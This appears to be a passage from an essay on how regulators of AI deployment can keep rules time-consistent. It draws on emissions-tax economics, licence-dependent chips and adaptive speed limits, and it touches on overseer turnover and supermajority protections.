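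A later overseer has fewer good excuses to reopen a rule that seldom needs revision. *Environmental Policy and Time Consistency* (Kennedy and Laplante, 2000) finds that an emissions tax doesn't need continual adjustment if each unit of pollution does the same damage, which may be an advantage over emissions trading. Harm per unit is also constant in the running example, which is why the charge stayed right when demand changed. The overseer might still waive the charge once customers depended on the system. Reserving the revenue for a popular purpose could make the charge harder to waive, although *Time Inconsistency in Environmental Policy* finds that such earmarking can't fully replace the ability to commit.

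Another possibility is to build the limit into the hardware, for example with chips that stop working unless the overseer renews a licence. This would help an overseer whose punishments are weak, because the deployer couldn't break the limit and accept the punishment. But it wouldn't stop the overseer from issuing more licences under pressure, unless several institutions had to agree to each one. A limit that nobody could change would avoid that problem, but it would restrict the deployer less as software improved, and nobody could correct a mistake in it.

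Some rules, such as Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit, need no commitment. Their definition of time consistency also rules out changes to the rule that a deployer could provoke by speeding up or slowing down. But they assume the overseer's preferences stay the same. If an election replaced an overseer whose discount factor was 0.95 with one whose factor was 0.5, the new overseer would want a looser limit, and only a legal obstacle such as a supermajority requirement would protect the existing limit.
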